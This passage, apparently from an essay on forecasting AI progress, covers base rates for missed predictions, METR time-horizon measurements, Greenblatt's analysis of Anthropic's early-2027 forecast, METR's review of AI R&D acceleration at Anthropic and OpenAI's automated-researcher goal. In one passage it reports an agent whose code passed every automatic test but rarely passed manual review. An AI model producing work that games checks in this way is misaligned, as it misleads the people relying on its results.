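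This version depends on a spending forecast that is already out of date. In Davidson's overall central case, the most expensive training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion. The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than that on a single model within a year. It graded the prediction a miss but says that it later came true, so spending apparently reached Davidson's 2036 level about a decade early. Many of the trials he expected by 2036 have therefore already taken place without producing AGI. The remaining chance depends on how much further computing power grows.

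### Which cases are in the record?

These formulas take the record as given, but the way people collect cases can distort it badly. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. With no hits in 44 cases, the rule of succession would give the next prediction a 2 per cent chance. It would give the same 2 per cent if those 30 people had also made a thousand correct predictions, because the list includes only misses. David Levy, a chess master, won his original bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, but he is on the list because he lost later extensions of it. The list is useful for finding examples, but Keenable says it is not a census.

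Lists of successes err in the opposite direction because they leave out failures. Davidson's evidence on ambitious technologies includes a list of 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list omits fields that never reached their goals, which is one reason he preferred 1/300 to the optimistic 1/50.

People who make many predictions can also dominate a record. Nine of the 30 people in Keenable's list made 23 of the 44 statements, and Elon Musk alone made six. Suppose a product takes ten years to build. An enthusiast who says every January that it will arrive that year makes ten promises and misses nine. A colleague who says at the start that it will take five years adds one more miss. The combined record has one hit in 11, but all 11 promises are about the same late product.

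By a standard statistical formula, *m* promises from one person carry as much information as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, Musk's six promises count as about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI promises, so a simpler remedy is to count only the first promise each person made about each product, then repeat the calculation with every promise included. If the two results are close, the repeated promises have little effect on the estimate.

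Censored cases, where the promise is still undelivered, need more care, because it is wrong either to drop them or to count them all as failures. Suppose three of five promises arrived, with slip ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 3, and the other two are still undelivered, having reached ratios of 1.4 and 2. If we drop the undelivered two, the share that arrives by a ratio of 1.5 is two in three, or 67 per cent, but this ignores the promise that has already passed 1.5 without arriving. If we count both as failures, the share is two in five, or 40 per cent, but the promise at 1.4 could still arrive by 1.5.

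The standard solution, the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. At a ratio of 1.2, one of the five promises is delivered, which leaves 4/5 undelivered. The record of another ends at 1.4. Of the three still under observation, one is delivered at 1.5, which leaves 2/3 of them undelivered. The estimated undelivered share is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 per cent, and the delivered share is 47 per cent. The calculation assumes that promises whose records end early are like the rest. An abandoned project is not, so it should stay in the count as undelivered at every later ratio.

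A young record can also be misleading, because a prediction can come true at any time before its deadline but can fail only when the deadline passes. Suppose 20 predictions all have deadlines five years away, and half of them will come true at a steady rate over that period. After two years, four have come true and none has failed, so the hit rate among settled predictions is 100 per cent. The compiler can avoid this by including every prediction made in a given year and waiting until all their deadlines have passed.

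A record that counts only promises whose deadlines have passed will overrepresent short ones, because their deadlines pass first. A record of promises made since 2020 would by now include many one-year promises but no ten-year ones. All of the State of AI Report's predictions cover about a year. If longer promises do worse, as Waymo's did, the success rate from such a record will be too high for them.

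The probability also depends on where the record starts. If it starts with a success, Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting that success, because the record was certain to include it. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone had started a record with the first of Waymo's two on-time openings that year, because it was on time. Only the second opening would then count as evidence, and the rule of succession would give the next city a 2/3 chance of opening on time instead of 3/4.

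### Averaging over several classes

When several classes seem relevant, the forecaster can calculate a probability from each and average them, giving more weight to the classes most like the new case. The next table shows this calculation for another 24-month promise, using invented inputs, equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout.

| Class | Never arrive | Median slip ratio | By month 24 | By month 48 | Weight if undelivered at month 24 |
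|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large engineering projects | 10% | 1.4 | 23% | 69% | 34% |
| Unsolved science | 70% | 3 | 0.4% | 6% | 43% |
| Product launches | 5% | 1 | 48% | 87% | 23% |
| Average | – | – | 23% | 54% | – |

A forecaster who doesn't know which of the three classes is the right one should average their probabilities, not their inputs. The average share that never arrives is 28 per cent and the average median slip ratio is 1.8. Putting those into the delay formula gives a 9 per cent chance by the deadline, while averaging the probabilities gives 23 per cent. The averaged inputs describe an intermediate project that belongs to none of the three classes.

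If the project misses its deadline at month 24, the forecaster learns something about which class it belongs to. Product launches had a 48 per cent chance of arriving by then, so a miss counts against that class, while a miss was likely for unsolved science. To update, she multiplies each class's weight by the chance of a miss in that class, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The chance of delivery by month 48 is then 40 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if she had kept the weights equal.

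The same correction can be larger for AGI. In an example from Davidson, first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights. After 64 years of failure, the weight on 1/10 has fallen from a third to 7 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave initial weights of 30 per cent each to the versions based on years, researchers and computing power, and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, with 1 per cent from more cautious inputs and 18 per cent from more aggressive ones.

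Davidson chose the weights by intuition, as anyone would have to, because there are too few AI promises to test them on. An average can also look more precise than it is. The 23 per cent in the table comes from estimates of 0.4, 23 and 48 per cent, and someone deciding whether to rely on the product should see all three and check whether the classes share cases. Tesla's missed dates could appear both in a class of driverless cars and in a class of Musk's earlier promises, and averaging the two would count the same delays twice.

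## What does a comparable task assessment add?

A comparable task assessment measures current systems on tasks similar to those promised and estimates how fast the systems are improving. This helps show how close they are to what was promised, whereas a record of past promises shows only how often such dates fail. The fullest public example concerns Anthropic, which said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave this about a 6 per cent chance. AI has since improved faster than he expected, though probably still too slowly to meet the date. The prediction was still open in early December 2026.

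### Five steps

Suppose a company says that within eight months AI will do a week of an engineer's work without help. An outsider could check the date like this, using invented numbers:

1. Restate the promise as tasks. AI must complete at least half of a random sample of engineering tasks that take a person 40 hours.
2. Measure present systems on similar tasks. On a test made of tidy programming problems, the best model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours.
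3. Correct for differences between the test and the real work. Real tasks are messier, so the outsider assumes that the model can manage only half that length, 2.5 hours.
4. Estimate the rate of progress. The length has been doubling every four months.
5. Compare it with the rate the date requires. Going from 2.5 to 40 hours takes four doublings, or 16 months at the present rate. The company has eight months, so its models would have to improve twice as fast as they have been.

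The third step is necessary because tests can make a system look more capable than it is. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

The size of the correction is usually a guess, but a bad guess has a limited effect on the forecast. In the example, the wait would be 12 months with no correction and about 25 months if the model could manage only a tenth of the test length. Each further halving of the length it can manage adds one doubling time to the wait. A mistake about the doubling time is worse, because if progress is half as fast as assumed, the whole wait doubles.

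### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure for the second and fourth steps. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. It describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI may finish them much sooner.

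If a person needs time *t* and the model's 50 per cent horizon is *h*, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 63 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.53. The same curve gives the model a 66 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 37 per cent chance of completing a 40-hour one. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of nearly two working days was therefore failing about one in five hour-long tasks, so a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to which tasks can safely be left to the model.

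METR's figures rose quickly in 2026.

| Model | METR's figure from | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours, later about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI described this problem when Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much, so nobody could be sure whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

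METR has also changed how it measures time horizons. In January 2026 it moved to a new version of its task suite, and the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four. In March it corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anyone comparing a forecast from 2025 with a result from 2026 is therefore comparing figures based on slightly different methods.

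These changes matter less than the disagreement about how fast the time horizon is growing. METR originally found that it doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of roughly four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, 8 if it doubled every four months, and about 17 if it doubled every 89 days.

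### What did Anthropic predict?

Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research starts with the wording, because Anthropic had said several different things.

| Statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei | It "could come as early as 2026", but could also take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
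| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

The blog post attributed its expectation to Amodei's essay, which was much more cautious. Only the blog post's version is a forecast that can clearly fail. The submission also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt took to mean perhaps an 80 per cent chance before January 2029. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the early-2027 view. Greenblatt decided to treat that view as a claim of roughly 50 per cent probability.

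Amodei's description of powerful AI was vivid but hard to test. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt restated this as three abilities:

- AI can do all or nearly all AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do it now.
- Once it has the necessary background, AI can do nearly all the scientific research that people could do remotely, for most companies in most of the relevant fields.
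- AI can do the vast majority of office jobs that people could do remotely.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. A company could also meet the test with an unreleased system.

Greenblatt's restatement may be stricter than Amodei intended. One AI might outperform any individual researcher and still be unable to replace a whole department, whose members know different things and correct each other. Greenblatt considered this looser reading and rejected it because Amodei had summed up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That seems right, since a country of geniuses should be able to organise its research without a human department.

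### Working backwards from March 2027

Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to prepare if Anthropic was right. Greenblatt therefore worked out what should happen in 2026 if powerful AI were to finish training in March 2027. Anthropic had published no such milestones, apart from Amodei's remarks about the share of code written by AI.

He took the order of events from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an equivalent system appears in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025, 27 months before that system appears. Anthropic's date was only 17 months away, so he compressed the scenario to about 60 per cent of its length.

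| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |
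| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

The tasks are a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company. Each task's length is the time it takes a competent engineer who has the right skills but doesn't know the project. A speed-up of 5 means that AI helps as much as if every research engineer did all their work, including meetings, five times faster.

Greenblatt multiplied the time horizon from METR's test by 0.5 to estimate the horizon for work of this kind. The factor was a guess about the previous six months, and he didn't know how the relationship would change. METR's tasks are easier to check than most of what engineers do, and the people METR times are contractors rather than the company's own staff. But a company can train a model on its own code, which might make the model better at internal work than at the test.

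He extrapolated the trend to METR time horizons of 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours at 80 per cent by the end of 2026. After the correction, AI would by that date succeed at a day's engineering work about half the time. In the compressed timeline, AI reaches that point in March and takes over nearly all research engineering by December.

The main problem was the required rate of progress. Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June means going from 8 hours to 80, or 3.3 doublings in three months, at about 27 days each. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around five and a half months, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as he thought likely. Even a large error in the factor of 0.5 would not explain a difference that large.

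### Why only 6 per cent?

Greenblatt's low estimate depended partly on the trend and partly on the work that would remain after it. AI that matches competent engineers on long tasks may still do worse than the best engineers on the hardest ones. It may also have a few persistent weaknesses that affect nearly every large project. Greenblatt thought powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering was automated, though he had some sympathy for the view that the gap would be short.

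He considered several reasons why progress might speed up enough anyway. AI could help to build better AI, but he estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only about 70 per cent, since research also needs ideas, experiments and computing power. A breakthrough could break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened only about once every ten years. The time horizon might start to grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct itself over several weeks may need little further improvement to work for several months. He agreed that this could happen but doubted that the change would be almost complete within the next two doublings.

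The objection he took most seriously was less technical. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do multi-step programming, and now it did so fairly well. Every specific benchmark seemed likely to reach its ceiling within a year or two, so perhaps the trend in time horizons was too abstract and too new to trust. This persuaded him to give a 15 per cent chance that engineers would be more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. He still thought powerful AI a few months later was less likely than not, even if AI had automated engineering by then.

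One reader checked the 6 per cent with the rule of succession described in the previous section. METR's trend had held for six years, so the chance that it would hold for another year was 7/8, and the chance of a break within two years was about 22 per cent. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of progress faster than the trend was about 11 per cent, and most such breaks would be too small to meet Anthropic's date. The agreement with Greenblatt is mildly reassuring, but the calculation assumes that speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, which people who expect AI to improve itself reject.

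Greenblatt also said in advance what would change his mind. If AI was making research engineers three times faster by June 2026 and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15 per cent. In that case, he would put the chance at 25 per cent by mid-2028 and 50 per cent by the start of 2031. If December 2026 looked the way he expected, with engineers 1.75 times faster and AI doing nearly a day's work, he would move his own dates slightly later.

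### The forecast meets 2026

METR's May figures for Mythos Preview reached both parts of the trend forecast, 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours at 80 per cent, almost eight months before the end of the year. Greenblatt had underestimated how fast AI would improve on this kind of task.

The result was also better for Anthropic than it may look. METR had tested the model in March. If the factor of 0.5 still held, 16 hours on METR's test corresponded to an eight-hour working day, and AI had met the compressed timeline's March milestone on time. But the June milestone of two-week tasks corresponds to 160 hours on the test, ten times the length at which METR stops trusting its measurements. The best public measure therefore became unreliable just as the two timelines began to diverge sharply.

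Preliminary results from MirrorCode, a longer test developed by METR and Epoch AI, suggest that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take people weeks. But doing some tasks is far from usually succeeding at randomly chosen work, which Greenblatt's milestone required. OpenAI's figures, discussed earlier, also make it harder to believe that AI was routinely doing two-week tasks alone in June, since people had stepped in during over half of its agents' successes at tasks of four to eight hours.

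The evidence about speed-ups is even harder to interpret. Anthropic had reported that its staff thought AI made them about four times as productive, which, taken literally, would pass Greenblatt's threshold of three. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that, on the simplest interpretation, Anthropic wouldn't mind losing all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour. He thought that very unlikely, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. His rough guess was 1.55 times for all technical work and 1.75 times for research engineering.

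His second guess, 1.75, is the speed-up he had expected only at the end of 2026, and it is very close to the compressed timeline's 1.8 for March. So even by a sceptic's estimate, engineers had received roughly the help that an early-2027 date would require at that stage.

In a personal note in July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speed-up instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, he found that researchers were more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and the one about quality is especially doubtful now that extra code takes so little effort to write.

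### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

Public evidence is also limited because AI companies use models they haven't released. In 2026 METR was able to look at some of these models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

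METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

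METR needed the unreleased models to see this. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models that had not been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. An outsider looking only at released models could have judged the trend differently.

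The factor of 1.9 is fairly sensitive to how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch AI's own. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. That makes Anthropic's more relevant to whether AI can do AI research, but less relevant to whether it matches Nobel Prize winners in biology.

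METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 per cent figure is a judgment that outsiders can't reproduce.

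Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. On average, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what people had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In a separate survey that May, METR (2026) had described such questions as flawed, because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately, but still a useful addition to other evidence.

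The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, engineers working ten times faster would speed up AI progress by about 70 per cent, so a twelvefold gain for individuals could go with roughly a doubling for the company. But he had predicted a much smaller acceleration for 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even METR's low figure of 1.3 is at the top of that range.

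### How much should outsiders trust METR's review?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

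Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. Still, METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was low. In November it criticised Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public version said AI had made research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was literally true, but most readers would have imagined a much smaller number.

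METR also explained how its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world.

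METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop AI from improving over the next twelve months. It said that it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Readers can sensibly treat this as a failure to find an obstacle rather than evidence that none exists.

### Is early 2027 still possible?

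The date has not passed, but METR's findings about autonomy fit Anthropic's prediction badly. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", but the compressed timeline had AI doing nearly all research engineering in December 2026, only weeks after METR finished its work.

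A rough extrapolation gives a similar picture. Suppose the METR horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and the factor of 0.5 still applies.

| Doubling time | Real engineering tasks AI would do half the time by March 2027 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 26 hours, about three working days |
| 4 months | 64 hours, about a week and a half |
| 2 months | 512 hours, about three months |

The last row assumes that METR's doubled pace applies to time horizons too, which nobody has shown. Even then, AI would reach three-month tasks about half a year after Greenblatt's timeline had it doing tasks of "many months". The starting value is only a lower bound, and if the true value was 32 hours, every figure in the table doubles. In the fastest case, AI would then be doing six-month tasks in March, which is too close to the September milestone to rule the date out. AI would still have to go from six-month tasks to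 matching whole research organisations within a few months.

Greenblatt made his 6 per cent estimate with sixteen months to go. The acceleration since then is a good reason to think he was too pessimistic about 2026 and to expect powerful AI sooner than he did. It is a weaker reason to expect powerful AI by early 2027, because so little time remains and AI was still mainly an assistant in October. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic follows his advice, powerful AI could be delayed further, and missing the predicted date would be partly deliberate.

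Outsiders may not learn the result immediately, since Anthropic could have such a system for some time before releasing it. McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. If AI obviously has none of Greenblatt's three abilities by July 2027, the blog post's prediction will have been wrong, because it said "we expect". Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House can't be falsified in this way, because it said only "could".

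## Can a named prediction be judged grounded without such an assessment?

Sometimes it can, because a company that promises to repeat something it has already done, as Waymo did with its new cities, can have good support for its date without new tests. When a company promises something nobody has built, a poor record of similar promises is a good reason for doubt, but it can't show that the company's evidence is weak. To judge that evidence, someone has to compare the promised work with what present systems do. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 looks unlikely as the company first worded it, though OpenAI has since published some evidence that supports the target.

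### Four separate judgements

A prediction is *grounded* if its stated evidence makes its date more credible than the base rate alone would. People often confuse this judgement with three others: that the prediction is probable, that its author believes it, and that it later came true. Suppose a start-up announces that its delivery robot will go on sale in June. In each row of this table, only one of the four judgements holds.

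| Only this holds | What happened |
|---|---|
| Probable | Companies meet nine in ten dates of this kind. The start-up gives no evidence, its chief executive privately expects September, and the robot arrives in September. |
| Supported | Companies meet one in ten such dates. The start-up publishes tests that raise the chance of June to 30 per cent. Its chief executive still expects September, and she is right. |
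| Believed | Companies meet one in ten such dates. The chief executive sincerely expects June but gives no evidence, and the robot arrives in September. |
| True | Companies meet one in ten such dates. A publicist invented the date to fill a press release, and the robot happens to arrive in June. |

A prediction can therefore be grounded but improbable, or come true without ever having had any support, so its outcome doesn't settle whether it was grounded.

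Belief is the hardest of the four to check, especially for an organisation. In a Redwood Research analysis of Anthropic's early-2027 date, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an official prediction needn't be the view of most employees. He also had trouble working out how confident the company was. "We expect" sounded to him like a chance above 50 per cent, while "could" and "pretty well on track" sounded more like one above 25 per cent. Outsiders can judge the support for a date without knowing how strongly the organisation believes in it, because private doubts don't weaken the evidence.

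### Can a bad record settle the matter?

The argument that it can depends on who should bear the burden of proof. A company can name a date in a sentence, while outsiders may need months to test whether it is realistic. If one in ten similar promises came true on time, it seems fair to start at 10 per cent and leave the speaker to give a reason for going higher. People can doubt Elon Musk's latest date for Tesla's software, for example, without testing the software. If nobody could criticise a date without testing the technology, a company could protect any date by promising something too ill-defined to test.

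This argument is a good guide to what to believe in the meantime, but a poor reason to call the prediction ungrounded. We can see whether a speaker has given evidence by reading the announcement, whatever the record of similar promises. If the speaker has given evidence, we can't judge its quality from the base rate. A doctor who knows that one person in a hundred has a disease can't conclude that the patient in front of her has no symptoms. Similarly, the few companies that kept their promises may have had excellent evidence beforehand, and the company now speaking may be another of them.

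The doubter's choice of class is also a problem. She might compare an automated researcher with a driverless taxi because she thinks both have to work nearly every time. A supporter could answer that research tolerates failure, since a laboratory can throw away nine bad experiments and keep the tenth. They disagree about how hard the promised work is, which a comparable task assessment is supposed to measure. When the doubter chose her class, she assessed that difficulty without measuring it.

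She could reply that she is comparing promises, so she needs similar promisers, not similar tasks. OpenAI, like Ford or Google before it, has investors to please and staff to recruit, and it decides what to announce and when. Kahneman and Tversky's argument for comparing overruns across very different fields would also support her.

The records described earlier only partly support this reply. The same chemical companies made much less accurate forecasts for pioneer plants than for familiar ones. Waymo missed its first date by years and later opened on time in seven out of seven cities. This case is weaker evidence because Waymo's managers had changed in between, although the work had changed much more. Any classification of promises therefore has to at least separate new work from repeated work.

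An outsider can usually judge whether a prediction is grounded without a full assessment, by checking whether anyone has shown a working version of what is predicted. The answer is enough to choose a rough starting probability, but not to tell how far a particular system still has to go or whether it is improving quickly enough.

### Combining the record with task evidence

A forecaster can use both the record and task evidence, since the record gives a starting probability and the evidence gives a reason to change it. Suppose that companies keep 10 of every 100 promises of some kind, and that outsiders find encouraging task evidence, such as a system that already does half the promised work, for 5 of the 10 promises that will be kept and 9 of the 90 that will not. The evidence is then five times as likely when the company will meet the date (50 per cent) as when it will not (10 per cent).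 Companies keep 5 of the 14 promises with this evidence, so finding it raises the chance from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

The factor of five is called a *likelihood ratio*. The general rule uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9. The next table gives the chance after the evidence for several starting points. A ratio below one means the evidence counts against the date.

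| Starting chance | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 68% | 81% |

Two people who agree completely about the tests can still arrive at probabilities of 21 and 68 per cent because they chose different reference classes. If the starting chance is 10 per cent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of five raises it to about 36 per cent, so the prediction is much better supported but still unlikely to come true.

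It is hard to justify a ratio as high as five. To measure the ratio, someone would have to find out what task evidence existed for old promises at a similar time before each deadline. Even then, the sample would be small. In a class of 20 promises, companies might have kept two. If encouraging evidence existed for both of those and for four of the 18 broken ones, the ratio would be 4.5, but it would drop to 2.25 if one of the two kept promises had lacked such evidence.

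The larger difficulty is that projects often show progress even when they will miss their dates. A company that will deliver in 2030 instead of 2028 should also have improving test results in 2026. The five driverless-car companies all had cars that drove themselves under supervision by their deadlines, but none had a driverless service. Task evidence should get a ratio of five only if it would be quite surprising in a project running two years late.

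Forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a company reports that its agents succeed more often, run for longer and cost more to use. Someone who gave each of these a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them would get 8, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to 47 per cent. But all three could follow from one improvement in the company's models, in which case the ratio for the whole report should be much closer to 2. The company also chose which figures to report and may have left out a dozen others.

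Uncertainty remains even with better access. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A forecaster would have almost no reason to change her estimate at the low end, but good reason to at the high end. For most predictions, it would be sensible to try several ratios and report the resulting range.

### What did OpenAI say it would build?

OpenAI's statements about March 2028 have changed since it first named the date.

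| When | Wording | A natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "a legitimate AI researcher", "a true automated AI researcher" | AI carries out whole research projects by itself |
| June 2026 | AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of the research, "in tandem with our own researchers" | People and AI share the work |
| September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher" able to work "under human supervision" | AI does research while people oversee it |

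In an October broadcast quoted by Engadget, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have its legitimate researcher by March 2028. In a post the next day, reproduced by Kellogg (2025), he called the dates "internal goals". TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the clearest definition from that week, a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, likewise took the term to mean AI that could handle entire projects.

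The June wording is from Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) interpreted it as a retreat from fully autonomous research, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki give social reasons, saying that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

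Another explanation is that Altman was naming a goal in October, whereas in June he and Pachocki were describing an "internal belief". The June essay still lists building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. A company can aim for a system that does whole projects while expecting to have one that does only part of the work by then. If that is what they meant, the June sentence is the closest OpenAI has come to a forecast, and it describes considerably less than the target. It is still too weak to score, because it is hedged with "may" and nobody knows how large a fraction is significant.

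In September OpenAI went back to the phrase "automated AI researcher" but added that the system would be supervised. The supervisor could be a person who approves every experiment or one who reads a report each month. Kahn told Fortune's readers that the system would be able to set its own research questions. It is natural to expect this of a researcher, but OpenAI's description doesn't include it.

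Judges should score the October 2025 wording, because it is the public promise that went with the date. They should record the later statements as separate promises. Otherwise, OpenAI could meet its deadline partly by lowering the standard. The June version is particularly easy to satisfy, since a lenient judge could argue that AI was already doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with people by the autumn of 2026.

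### What the record and the task evidence imply

None of the five driverless-car companies had a driverless service on time, which gives a 14 per cent chance under the rule of succession. The same rule gives 5 per cent from Rodney Brooks's chart. Fewer than one in ten nuclear projects finished on time, although their builders knew that a reactor could be built. About 10 per cent seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that OpenAI meets the October 2025 version of its goal. Someone who thinks an automated researcher is mainly an improved version of present agents could reasonably start higher.

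The company gave itself 29 months. The researcher would arrive in early 2029 at the nuclear projects' typical slip ratio of 1.4, and in early 2031 at Cruise's ratio of 2.2.

The newest public evidence on task completion is an update OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. This measure is stricter than the September one, which counted some tasks as successes even though people had intervened. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives more of the breakdown by type of work.

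| Work | Latest success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 35%, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
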